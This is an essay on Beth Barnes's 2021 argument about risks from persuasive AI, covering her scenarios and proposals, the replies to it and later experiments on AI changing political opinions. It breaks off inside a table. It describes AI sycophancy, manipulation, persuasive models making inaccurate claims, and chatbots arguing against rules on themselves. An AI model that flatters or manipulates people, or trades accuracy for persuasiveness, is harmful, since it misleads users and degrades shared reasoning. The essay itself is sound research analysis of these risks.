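# Beth Barnes's "Risks from AI persuasion" and the evidence since

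## Barnes's 2021 case that AI could become highly persuasive

In December 2021 Beth Barnes published *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay about what could follow if AI systems became good at changing people's minds. She described how AI could come to shape what people believe and make a society worse at reasoning its way to decisions. This harm could occur without AI systems seizing power in pursuit of goals nobody meant to give them, which was the familiar account of catastrophic risk from AI. Barnes worked at OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and left in 2022 to found METR, a Berkeley group that measures what AI models can do, according to TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026).

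Barnes credited much of the thinking to Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed accounts of how advanced AI might unfold, but warned that the text might not match his views. She also thanked Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, for "lots of help". Shulman has also discussed the potential benefits of AI advice. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described how trustworthy AI advisers could transform government and might have let the world avoid COVID-19.

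Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair means or unfair. Both a doctor who explains a patient's scan and a swindler who forges one are persuading. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as with the forged scan or a friend's well-timed guilt trip. Applied to people, the word usually implies intent, but whether AI systems have intentions is disputed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a way to avoid this dispute when defining the related idea of deception, which is to count any case where a system's output is false or leads people to false beliefs, whatever the system intends, if anything. This definition makes fewer distinctions, but that is often enough for Barnes's purposes, because some of the harm she feared comes from systems that nobody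 designed to mislead.

Collective epistemics is how well a society forms, checks and corrects its shared beliefs. It depends on newspapers, courts and laboratories, and on ordinary people's willingness to change their minds for good reasons. A society could hold mostly true beliefs for a while and still have poor collective epistemics, if those beliefs came from whoever owned the most persuasive AI and nobody could tell when it was wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the same worry a year before Barnes, in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He expected slow progress and improving defences, leading to "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one".

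In a note at the start of her essay, Barnes said she was unsure how to classify the problem. She was "moderately confident" that thinking about powerful persuasion helps in understanding existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. She did not know whether persuasion was a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), or just one factor in how the world might change over a decade or two. There are grounds for each reading. Better alignment would fix an assistant that flatters users who want the truth, but it would not stop a propaganda bot that already does exactly what a ministry of propaganda wants.

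By the time she published, Barnes thought her draft focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before strategic, misaligned AI. She now suspected that the larger danger was a world that solves alignment in a narrow sense while people are still not "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasive technology from distorting how they reflect on their values. She thought persuasion, considered separately from alignment, was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as alignment failure, but that it might play a significant part across society in a quarter of the existential scenarios that resemble alignment failure.

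### Three thresholds for persuasive AI

"Persuasive" is too vague to use in a forecast, so Barnes wrote three pass-or-fail tests for AI systems. Each test describes an outcome that has about a 50% chance of happening to a given person.

She called the most demanding one highly competent persuasion. Someone first warns a person from a present-day industrialised society that they are about to meet an AI with a simulated face, which can fake convincing footage and pictures and may try to deceive or manipulate them. The person can then talk to this charismatic avatar for as long as they like, and it may show them fake sources. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information and would keep choosing it for the next few days, unless another system convincingly talked them out of it.

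The warning makes this test hard to pass. However, the AI only has to win trust for a matter of days, and it does not have to implant any particular belief. Barnes reasoned that lasting influence does not require a single permanent conversion. If a person trusts one adviser above the rest and returns to it before the effect of the last conversation fades, each visit renews the trust, and the adviser's influence can continue indefinitely.

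Her companion bot is a milder case. A developer tailors an AI persona to one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is about a 50% chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. The persona must also influence the person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and its operator must have full control over which opinions it conveys. This control makes the attachment a public concern, because no company decides which opinions a human spouse expresses.

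The assistant bot is highly competent at giving a person correct and relevant information for daily life, on matters where the person knows the right answer, and it generally sounds knowledgeable and wise. As a result, again with a probability of about a half, the person turns to it for advice on questions where they do not know the answer, and expects it to be more reliable than their human friends. They let it filter much of the information that reaches them, for instance by reading its personalised news summaries, and they become locked in to that product. The person naturally infers that an adviser that is right about everything they can check is probably right about the rest. This holds only if the accuracy carries over, and an assistant can be excellent on recipes and tax forms while its answers on a contested war merely sound good. The definition requires deference, filtering and lock-in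 as well as heavy use.

### What the 15% and the 30% measure

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes gave a 15% probability that highly competent persuasion would become technically possible at least one year before AI can plan strategically over long horizons, given something like $100m of effort on top of general progress in machine learning. She gave the companion bot and the assistant bot 30% each on the same terms. These are not the chances that such systems will appear or do harm.

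Because of the last condition, the 30% estimate depends heavily on the pace of AI as well as on a judgement about human minds. Barnes had in mind a point at which AI systems can make general plans across different domains over months, well enough to automate, say, 90% of a chief executive's job. From about then on, she reasoned, the outcome depends mostly on whether alignment has succeeded, and manipulation is just one of the tools that a power-seeking system might use. Persuasive AI therefore matters as a separate force in society only if it arrives before that point. A forecaster who thinks companion bots are easy to build could still give them a low probability because they expect strategic AI to follow within months.

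The figures don't cover whether anyone will spend the money, how many people will use the result, or what it will do to them. The three numbers also can't be added together, because one world could contain all three kinds of system. Barnes called them "very made-up numbers" and expected more thinking to change them a lot. They show little more than that she considered the strongest form unlikely and the two milder ones real possibilities. In the same passages she wrote about a span of five to ten years, with conversational AI and realistic avatars well developed in five years and very hard to tell from the real thing in ten.

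### Why persuasion suits machine learning

Many machine-learning systems improve by producing an output, receiving a score and adjusting so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This works best when scores are fast and plentiful. A conversation lasts minutes, and a developer can immediately record whether the other person clicked, cheered up or reported a new opinion. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and it can't be tried a million times. Barnes found it plausible that AI could therefore become highly persuasive several years before it became good at long-range planning, a longer gap than the one year her probabilities require. Training a system to change the opinions people hold several days later would still be far easier than training it to act in the world over years. A model can also start by imitating skilled human persuaders, and the attitude a person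 expresses during the conversation is a useful early sign of success.

She roughly estimated what the data would cost. If a company paid people $20 an hour to chat with its AI and then report their opinions, $100m would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats, each with a score attached. That is about a year's full-time work for 2,500 people. The $100m doesn't cover computing or engineers, so the estimate is better read as a demonstration that the data are affordable than as a project budget. It also covers only opinions reported right after each chat. Paying for a second ten-minute session some days later, to see whether the change had lasted, would cut the number of chats to 15 million, which is still a lot of data.

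Training a system to explain things correctly costs more than training it to be convincing, and this part of the argument does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. Labellers, the people whose ratings guide the training, can tell whether an explanation convinced them, but they often can't tell whether it was correct, so someone has to hire a specialist. If an expert took one hour at $100 to check each explanation (figures chosen only for illustration), the same $100m would buy a million checked explanations, a thirtieth of the number of chats. Barnes knew this problem from her work at OpenAI, where, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she had evaluated techniques for "scalable oversight", which are ways for people to supervise AI on work they cannot easily judge.

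When raters can recognise a wrong answer, a system has to be correct to convince them. But when raters share a misconception, or when the truth is complicated and a neat falsehood sounds better, a system trained on their approval will learn the falsehood. Commercial pressure adds to the problem, because customers' reactions are the easiest training signal to collect. Barnes expected that training on naive customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and so entrench their existing beliefs, a tendency now called sycophancy. This argument needs fewer assumptions than any of her others, because it requires only that developers optimise what they can measure, not a breakthrough or a propagandist.

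She also guessed that much of persuasive skill is standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a convincing show of empathy and group membership, all of which language models pick up easily, and that comparatively little of it is careful, consistent argument. Some early signs supported this guess. OpenAI's own researchers had trouble telling short news articles by GPT-3 from human ones. People had attributed feelings to much weaker programs, from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist, to the companion app Replika, which some users believed suffered when left alone. These reactions don't show that people would take their opinions from a machine, and in 2021 there was little evidence about whether they would.

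Her remaining reasons concern scale. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements or leaflets do, though Barnes admitted that good data are hard to find. This kind of influence is limited by time. A canvasser can hold only one conversation at a time, and no political party can supply every voter with a companion, but software can talk to many people at once and be a companion to each of them. On this reasoning, AI could have a large effect without arguing better than a person, as long as people spend many hours with it. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) later observed that building AI into mental health tools, life advice services, assistants and companion apps gives it more opportunity to persuade. Barnes treated what the most charismatic humans could achieve, given plenty of time and information about their target, as a lower bound on what is possible.

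Money was also available to develop persuasive AI. Companies spent roughly $400bn on digital advertising in 2020, and Barnes put worldwide spending on propaganda at perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, though she had found no reliable estimate. The entertainment industry also had reason to pay for attractive, steerable characters. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaoice reportedly had two to three million users on its "Virtual Lover" platform, and its Japanese version had supposedly sold products at a much higher rate than ordinary advertising campaigns. Barnes noted that a large market doesn't necessarily produce good research, since the pharmaceutical industry is enormous, yet DeepMind, an AI laboratory, built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

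### Her reasons for doubt

Barnes's main objection to the strongest form of persuasion is evolutionary. Our ancestors lived among people who stood to gain by manipulating them, so natural selection should have favoured those who were good at manipulating others and hard to manipulate themselves. If a few clever sentences could take control of a person, someone would probably have found them long ago. There should therefore be few easy ways left to manipulate people, especially for an untrusted party that has little time and wants the target to do something important.

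Because of those qualifications, the objection applies most to highly competent persuasion, where the person begins on guard. It applies less to a companion or assistant that has been kind or correct for months and that the person now trusts, although ancestral humans had reason to be wary of people close to them too. Natural selection also did not prepare people for an opponent practised on 30 million conversations. Barnes countered the objection by noting that people can hold a conviction despite overwhelming evidence, as do some patients with brain damage who believe that impostors have replaced their families. She conceded that inducing a chosen belief looks much harder than producing one of these "natural" delusions. Her suggestion that the sense of whom to trust might be similarly easy to disturb, and that this might help to explain cults, is speculation.

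Barnes also saw reasons for caution in the historical record. MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of the 1950s and 1960s, sought drugs and techniques for controlling minds and had little success. Barnes had the impression that the CIA had not run it carefully or effectively, which makes its failure weaker evidence than it first appears. Faked photographs had also existed for a long time without doing much damage.

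Measurements of ordinary political persuasion are evidence against even the moderate forms. Canvassing and similar efforts in the United States seemed to Barnes to have quite small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. If brief exposure to the right message could transform people's views, she argued, there should be more visible cases of people changing their minds after one film or article. A review she consulted listed a few cases where propaganda or misinformation had a measurable effect, typically one or two percentage points of the vote.

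Barnes answered that these studies tested small amounts of exposure. In most of the propaganda cases, people had watched a few minutes of television a week, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of hours of personal conversation with something they like. That is a fair point, but it relies on an effect that hadn't been measured. The case for moderate persuasion rests on the comparison with an opinionated spouse, but Barnes had no firm figure for how much a spouse changes anyone's views and listed the question among those she wanted someone to research. Small effects may also matter more than they seem to, since one or two points decide some elections.

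Barnes identified a weakness in her training-signal argument. What people say right after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will think or do a month later, because they may be polite or only briefly impressed. A system trained on such reports could become very good at getting people to say they agree while changing little about their lives. Follow-up surveys and records of how users behave over longer periods would help, and companies could collect such records more easily once people talked to AI personas regularly. But these data would take longer and cost more to collect than the 30 million chats.

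This reflects a distinction between the beliefs that guide a person's actions and the beliefs a person professes. Barnes thought that many absurd-seeming opinions are better understood as costly signals, with which people show loyalty to their group by asserting something outsiders find ridiculous. Professed beliefs of this sort are probably easier to change, and changing them matters less. An AI that persuaded thousands of people to repeat a conspiracy theory might not change how they spend their money or treat their neighbours. But she did not think the two kinds of belief were wholly separate. The more people profess a belief, the more likely someone is to take it seriously and act on it.

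Finally, Barnes was wary of worries about persuasion because social media and the culture wars had made them fashionable. She also had the impression that most past alarms about epistemic decline had been wrong; social media, for example, probably did not increase polarisation. She concluded that such claims should meet a somewhat higher standard of evidence.

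## Her scenarios for society, her proposals and the first responses

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes expected very persuasive AI to harm society because of how ideologies, meaning political and religious outlooks, gain followers over time. She began by observing that people generally want to fix their own beliefs in place and pass them on. Ideologies that strongly encourage this, as some religions do, tend to grow.

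Two things limit that growth today. Children and converts often pick up a diluted version of a doctrine or drop it, and ideas that repeatedly contradict people's experience tend to lose followers. Barnes expected highly persuasive AI to weaken both limits. An AI tutor or companion available at all hours could teach a doctrine accurately and keep followers from drifting away, and a false doctrine with good persuaders would lose fewer followers when experience contradicted it.

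Fear would add to the effect, because people who know that rival groups have such AI have a reason to avoid any content their own group hasn't approved and to keep their children away from it. At the extreme, Barnes foresaw either ideological groups almost completely cut off from one another or stable authoritarianism. Both are forms of lock-in, in which beliefs or values become very hard to revise. Such a society would make little moral progress and cooperate badly, and she thought it more likely to mishandle technologies that could end humanity.

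Modest changes in how a creed spreads can add up over generations. Suppose, for illustration, that followers have one child each on average, 60% of those children keep the creed, and every ten followers win two converts. Each generation is then 80% as large as the last, and after five generations the group is a third of its original size. If 90% of children keep the creed and every ten followers win three converts, each generation is 20% larger than the last, and after five the group is two and a half times its original size.

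This works only for a group with better tools than its rivals, so unequal access to persuasive AI would make a single dominant ideology more likely. If every group had equally good tools, all of their members would be harder to win over. The distribution of beliefs would then stay roughly as it is, and isolated groups would be the more likely outcome.

### What the argument assumes

Barnes claimed that ideologies currently pass between people with low fidelity, but her own figure for how rarely Americans switch parties is evidence against this. Adults already rarely change their politics, so AI can't make such changes much rarer. There is more room for AI to affect how politics passes from parents to children, and all three of her scenarios include AI tutors.

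Truth limits persuasion more on some subjects than on others. Religious doctrines and broad political values rarely face a decisive test, so there is little constraint for AI to loosen. Beliefs about crops or vaccines do get tested. Barnes warned of "lots of things like Lysenkoism", the Soviet campaign that rejected genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories. That campaign lasted for decades and did great harm without AI, but the Soviet Union eventually abandoned it. Lock-in would require AI to prevent even such late corrections, and this is the least supported step in the argument.

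People making true claims could also use persuasive AI. The claim that it would favour falsehood on balance rests on Barnes's point that a convincing system is easier to train than a correct one. She also noted that AI might make public debate less lopsided by supplying skilled advocacy for populist views, which lack it because most universities, newsrooms and big technology companies are staffed by people well to the left of the median American.

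Barnes supported the link from fear to isolation with survey evidence about marriage. In 2016 about 25% of people in the UK said they would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party, a significantly larger share than in 2008, and about 40% of Americans said they would be upset. Yet it wasn't obvious that marriages across party lines were becoming rarer, and disliking an in-law's politics is far less extreme than isolating a child from outside ideas. The questions Barnes wanted researched included how often parents choose a school that matches their faith and how much they will pay for it.

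The route to authoritarianism has firmer support, because governments already try to manage opinion. Barnes cited estimates that party workers wrote about 500 million Chinese social media posts, or 0.5% of the total, which seemed to her "a very ripe task for automation". The Communist Party's propaganda department had published plans to use AI for "thought management". In 2017 companies withdrew and modified two chatbots, Xiaoice and BabyQ, to stop them saying negative things about the party. However, Bolsover and Howard (2019) had found, in data from 2016, that the Chinese state was not using automation in its propaganda. The evidence for intent is good, but it is an assumption that AI would make such control both effective and permanent.

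### Three scenarios for 2026 and 2031

Barnes described what governments, companies and citizens might do after five and ten years in pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios. She did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The table lists her most concrete predictions.

| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companions** | 2026: almost all teenagers try one; 30% of young single people use one regularly; advertisers pay for product mentions. 2031: companies use them to turn the public against regulation. | 2026: China prohibits romantic and sexual chatbots. 2031: 1% of people give money to an AI-driven cult or regularly chat with an AI promoting one. | 2026: about 5% of people use romantic chatbots, with some embarrassment. |
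| **Assistants** | 2026: much worse than a human assistant. 2031: people trust them above friends on some technical and "big picture" questions. | 2026: they argue well for the user's existing view and caricature the other side; users are fairly locked in. 2031: still telling people what they want to hear. | 2026: useful but plainly limited. 2031: they steer away from hot-button topics; most people prefer certified-truthful AI. |
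| **Tutors** | 2031: the main way children learn; authoritarian states tune them to instil an ideology. | 2031: slow uptake in rich countries; barely better at indoctrination than ordinary schooling. | 2031: non-ideological, open projects produce the best tutors, and many people use them. |
| **State propaganda** | 2026: authoritarian states spend about $100m a year on research and billions on output; bots pass for people. 2031: persuasion through companions and assistants grows steadily stronger. | 2026: gentle nudges on minor issues and much faster censorship. 2031: significantly more effective control. | 2026: heavy-handed, and widely ridiculed. 2031: still clumsy, with little effect on real beliefs. |
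| **Rules on chatbots** | 2026: moral panic, but no ban on companions. 2031: Western governments make AI pass on official guidance, for instance about voting. | 2026: the same duty to pass on guidance. 2031: a ban on personas that push conspiracy theories or seek users' money or more of their time. | 2026: no romantic chatbots for under-18s. 2031: industry bodies or governments enforce standards of truthfulness. |

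The central scenario ends with the world "on track for a traditional alignment failure scenario", in which assistants understand their users very well but do little to help those users understand what the AI knows. Training on customer feedback, which Barnes had already warned about, is enough to cause this even if nobody sets out to spread propaganda. In this scenario, rules requiring AI to explain itself don't help, because they never define a correct explanation and developers train their systems to give reasons that only sound plausible.

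In the pessimistic scenario, well-intentioned measures also do damage. Western technology companies, under pressure over fake news, use AI to attach corrections to posts, and refine the corrections by measuring how well they change readers' minds. Barnes thought this would end up very close to training an AI to persuade people of official experts' views. Ten years on, fear of misinformation makes people eager to lock in their own side's beliefs. In the most extreme version, a short video can take over someone's mind, and people need protective filters to stay sane.

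The optimistic scenario relies heavily on persuaders being ineffective. Lasting changes of opinion are slow to measure, and nobody has a strong incentive to achieve them over years, so state propaganda stays crude. Society also has to agree on some common sources of fact, such as Wikipedia, that companies can train their systems against.

The three scenarios overlap. The duty to pass on official guidance begins five years earlier in the central scenario than in the pessimistic one, and in both, AI personas are as funny and charismatic as some of the best humans by 2031. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of which scenario has come about. The scenarios are more useful as a list of separate claims to check, and the deadline for the five-year claims is December 2026.

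### The size of the risk and what to do about it

Barnes estimated that persuasion, as a separate problem, carries about a tenth as much risk of catastrophe as misaligned AI. She also estimated that persuasion across society would play a significant part in about a quarter of the catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 10% (a figure chosen only for illustration), the separate problem would add about one percentage point, while the quarter would be two and a half points of the original 10%. Preventing persuasion would not necessarily avert the catastrophes in that quarter, because the misaligned AI would still be there. She expected some form of deception in almost all alignment failures, and she thought most work on either problem would help with the other. On that view, persuasion deserves attention even if its separate risk is only a tenth as large,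 provided that useful work on it is fairly tractable.

*Risks from AI persuasion* lists four places to intervene:

1. Keep highly persuasive AI from becoming common, by not building it or by limiting the time people spend with it.
2. Learn to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, and have society ban or label the manipulative ones.
3. Build AI that can recognise manipulative content on a large scale, and let individuals use it to filter what they see.
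4. Give people other defences, such as training in critical thinking or ways to check that they are talking to a human.

Barnes was most excited about the second and third. She saw filters as perhaps the most natural project for the large AI laboratories, which could also open their systems to outside audits. Restraint in building looked hard because "everyone's so excited about building powerful AI". She doubted that critical thinking and similar approaches would scale, but thought certificates showing who is human might be useful.

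Timing matters in this plan because Barnes thought there was probably a "point of no return". Once very persuasive systems are widespread, whoever controls them can take over any effort to guarantee truthful AI, for example by convincing the public that their own product is the truthful one. But if people already rely on truthful assistants and filters when powerful persuasion arrives, those tools can protect them. She concluded that people need to build, adopt and trust truthful systems before very persuasive ones become widespread.

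This argument is plausible if one company or government dominates persuasion, but where several compete, each has a motive to expose the others' false guarantees. The remedy also has a weakness, because a filter that people trust above their own judgement, and that decides what information reaches them, comes close to Barnes's own definition of an assistant bot. Such a filter is safer only if it is accurate, which its users may not be able to check. Barnes partly acknowledged this, writing that it would be hard, even in a careful attempt to ensure truthfulness, to avoid "locking in our existing biases and assumptions".

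Her advice to AI companies follows from the training problem. They should make it easier to train models to give correct explanations, and stop tuning models on naive customer feedback. She wanted them to prohibit persuasive uses of their models and support products that help people understand the world, such as those of the research organisation Ought. She suggested that OpenAI could extend WebGPT, a model that looked up answers on the web. Companies could also begin to certify truthfulness by first measuring it, then guaranteeing it in narrow situations and gradually widening the guarantee. They should train models to be factual and neutral before training them on particular values.

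She proposed that researchers outside the AI companies write a guide teaching labellers to judge truthfulness better than social media fact-checkers did. She complained that the fact-checking she had seen appealed to experts instead of giving arguments, and that platforms had wrongly removed posts suggesting COVID-19 came from a laboratory. She thought other companies would adopt a good guide to save themselves work, since AI21 had copied and pasted OpenAI's terms of use. She also suggested a browser extension that would keep the ideas in a text or video but remove powerful rhetoric or replace the actors with less attractive ones.

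A ban on "any kind of persuasion" would be hard to apply as written, since it would cover a vaccination campaign as well as a fraud. The labelling guide is more modest, and developers could use it without deciding where persuasion becomes manipulation.

### The first replies

In a long comment on *Risks from AI persuasion*, one reader, probably Kokotajlo, agreed with the main argument but found Barnes too focused on exotic possibilities. The commenter did not expect even her milder tests to be met within five years, and described a more mundane 2026. In this scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper, so one censor with AI tools does the work of hundreds or thousands. Propaganda becomes twice as effective. If each weekly hour of slanted media used to move a person two percentile points along the ideological spectrum, it now moves them four. Even without chatbots, the commenter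 considered this world "really dangerous", because the ideologies with the newest tools would absorb the others and become more dogmatic.

The point about censorship is strong, because deleting a post works whether or not AI can persuade anybody. The point about propaganda depends on the starting figure, which the comment gave only as an example. The studies Barnes had consulted found small effects, which may still be small when doubled. Groups without the newest tools would also have to lack them long enough to lose ground.

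Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he published in August 2021. It included far more AI propaganda and censorship, and liberals and conservatives using separate technology by 2026, which is close to Barnes's isolated groups. When Collier (2026) asked him how that part had turned out, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he replied, "I basically missed this." He thought it had happened, but less than he had feared. He suggested that one reason was that technology companies had become less willing to tilt online debate through moderation, and that some had changed political sides. He was still very unsure how much effect bots have, because the people who run them don't publish their results. He added that a company would need to measure whether each user was being influenced in order to slant a chatbot subtly, the same difficulty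 Barnes had seen in training for lasting persuasion.

Kokotajlo also tested Barnes's prediction that companies would use companions to lobby against regulation. He asked GPT-3 five times for its view of an imaginary bill to stop chatbots persuading people. Two answers supported the bill, two opposed it and one was confused. He took this as mild confirmation that chatbots would start arguing on their own behalf, without a company prompting them, once such ideas were common in public debate, and that the result would then depend on what their training rewarded. Five mixed answers are weak evidence, and his question had already mentioned that some opponents of the bill believed chatbots deserve moral status.

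Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, pointed out a gap in Barnes's contrast between training a system to convince and training it to be correct. He said it is as easy to ask labellers whether an argument convinced them in philosophy as in any other subject, but nobody knows how to check whether the argument is right, because there is little agreement on what makes a philosophical argument correct. He considered progress on that question, which he called metaphilosophy, crucial to defending against AI persuasion, and asked Barnes why she hadn't mentioned it.

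Much manipulation, such as forging a source or falsely claiming to be human, can be caught without a theory of philosophical truth. Dai's objection is strongest on questions of value, where there may be no fact to check, and Barnes had come to see these as the larger danger. The certified AIs in her optimistic scenario mostly avoid such questions by reporting what different groups believe. This is a reasonable policy for a product, but it does little to help someone decide which group is right.

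A third dispute concerned her statement that there are no clear examples of "easy and scalable ways to influence people". One commenter offered direct-response marketing as an example, such as junk mail and online sales advertisements, where companies constantly test one version against another and see the effect on revenue. Another replied that rigorous studies find tiny effects from advertising, and cited work by Johnson and colleagues (2017) covering 2.2 billion Google ads. The first commenter was asked three times for the research behind the marketing claim, but only pointed again to the industry's history of successful tests.

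The sceptic had better evidence than the marketer, but they were partly talking about different quantities. Comparing two advertisements shows which one sells more, but finding out how many customers would have bought anyway requires a group that sees no advertisement. A tiny effect can still be profitable. If an advertisement persuades one extra person in a thousand, showing it to a million people brings in a thousand extra customers. That is persuasion at scale in the marketer's sense, and it could matter in a close election. But it is much weaker than the influence over individuals that Barnes's argument about ideologies requires, and buying a product is a poor proxy for changing a conviction.

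Posts that link to *Risks from AI persuasion* include *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022) and two by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, *Project ideas: Epistemics* and *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?* (both 2024). The academic paper *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* cites Barnes and three papers from 2023 and 2024 for the broad use of "persuasion" to cover both rational argument and manipulation. One practical reason it gives for this usage is that people or AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix the two, and in many cases, such as a selective choice of true facts, there may be no bright line between them. That would complicate Barnes's two favourite interventions, which both require somebody to draw the line.

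## Experiments on changing minds in conversation, 2024 to 2026

Barnes had little direct evidence in 2021 about how far a conversation with AI could change someone's opinions. Researchers have since tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly with the same design. Each participant rates a view, such as their support for a policy, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign the participant to chat with an AI told to argue for one side or to a control group, which often chats with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards the participant rates the view again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). An effect of 10 pp could mean everyone moved 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved 50 points and the rest didn't move.

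Some earlier studies tested short written messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reported that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, but such ratings are weaker evidence than a change of mind. In the same year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories through conversations with AI, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Persuasion by AI can therefore make beliefs more accurate, though Costello and others showed in 2026 that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

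### What makes an AI more persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), led or co-led three of the main experiments. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in the UK, with a combined sample of 76,977 people. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

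Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 percentage points because of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of open-source models. It raised the effect of a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 percentage points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

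This result supports Barnes's argument that persuasion is easy to train because people can report their opinions right after a chat. The training also used less than 0.2% of the 30 million chats she had allowed for. However, it made the leading commercial models only about 0.6 percentage points more persuasive. Barnes had also expected that imitating skilled persuaders would give a model a good start, but training models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive AI conversations produced no significant gain.

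Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Barnes thought that someone who knew the structure of a person's beliefs could target persuasion better. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in some conditions nine further facts such as age and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.4 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These studies used only short profiles, so they don't show how persuasive an AI companion could be after months of private conversation.

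The gains in persuasion came with losses in accuracy. The *Science* team used an AI fact-checker to assess 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. They compared its ratings with those of professional human fact-checkers. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 pp, or 26.5 pp among those who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

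Barnes had predicted this problem when she argued that it is easier to train a system to be convincing than to be correct. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the false claims may appear because a model producing more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. Checking each claim would not solve the whole problem. Rand, a senior researcher on the *Science* paper, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

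### Voters and campaign advertisements

Choosing a candidate is a harder test of persuasion than rating a policy, because most voters already have a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Over 2,300 Americans took part. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a pro-Harris AI, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about ten points.

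Stated voting intentions changed too. In the US, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, support for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after a pro-Carney conversation. These figures compare answers before and after the chat, so they may include some change that a neutral chat would also have produced. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics found the largest shift, in double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it.

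Barnes's main reason for doubting even moderate persuasion was that ordinary campaigning has small effects, and these results bear on that reason. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

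That comparison sets an experiment against real-world campaigns. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a fairer one in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* by testing AI and a campaign-style video in the same survey. The 30- to 60-second video raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 pp, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3 pp. On the minimum wage, AI moved opinion by 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for an advertisement in an earlier study.

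AI was therefore about one and a half to two times as effective as an advertisement, although it also had more of each person's time. The video's 13.5 pp effect suggests that the other figures are also higher than they would be in ordinary life. If one short advertisement normally had that much effect, campaigns would find elections much easier to win. Paid participants are attentive and answer immediately, and a view about college fees is easier to change than a vote. The ratio of AI's effect to the advertisement's is probably a better guide to AI's power than the raw number of points.

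### AI against expert humans

One question Barnes wanted someone to research was "How persuasive are the best humans?" In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against five groups of people. Each participant had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, on one of ten UK policies. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

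The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies that every group argued about. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

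| Persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
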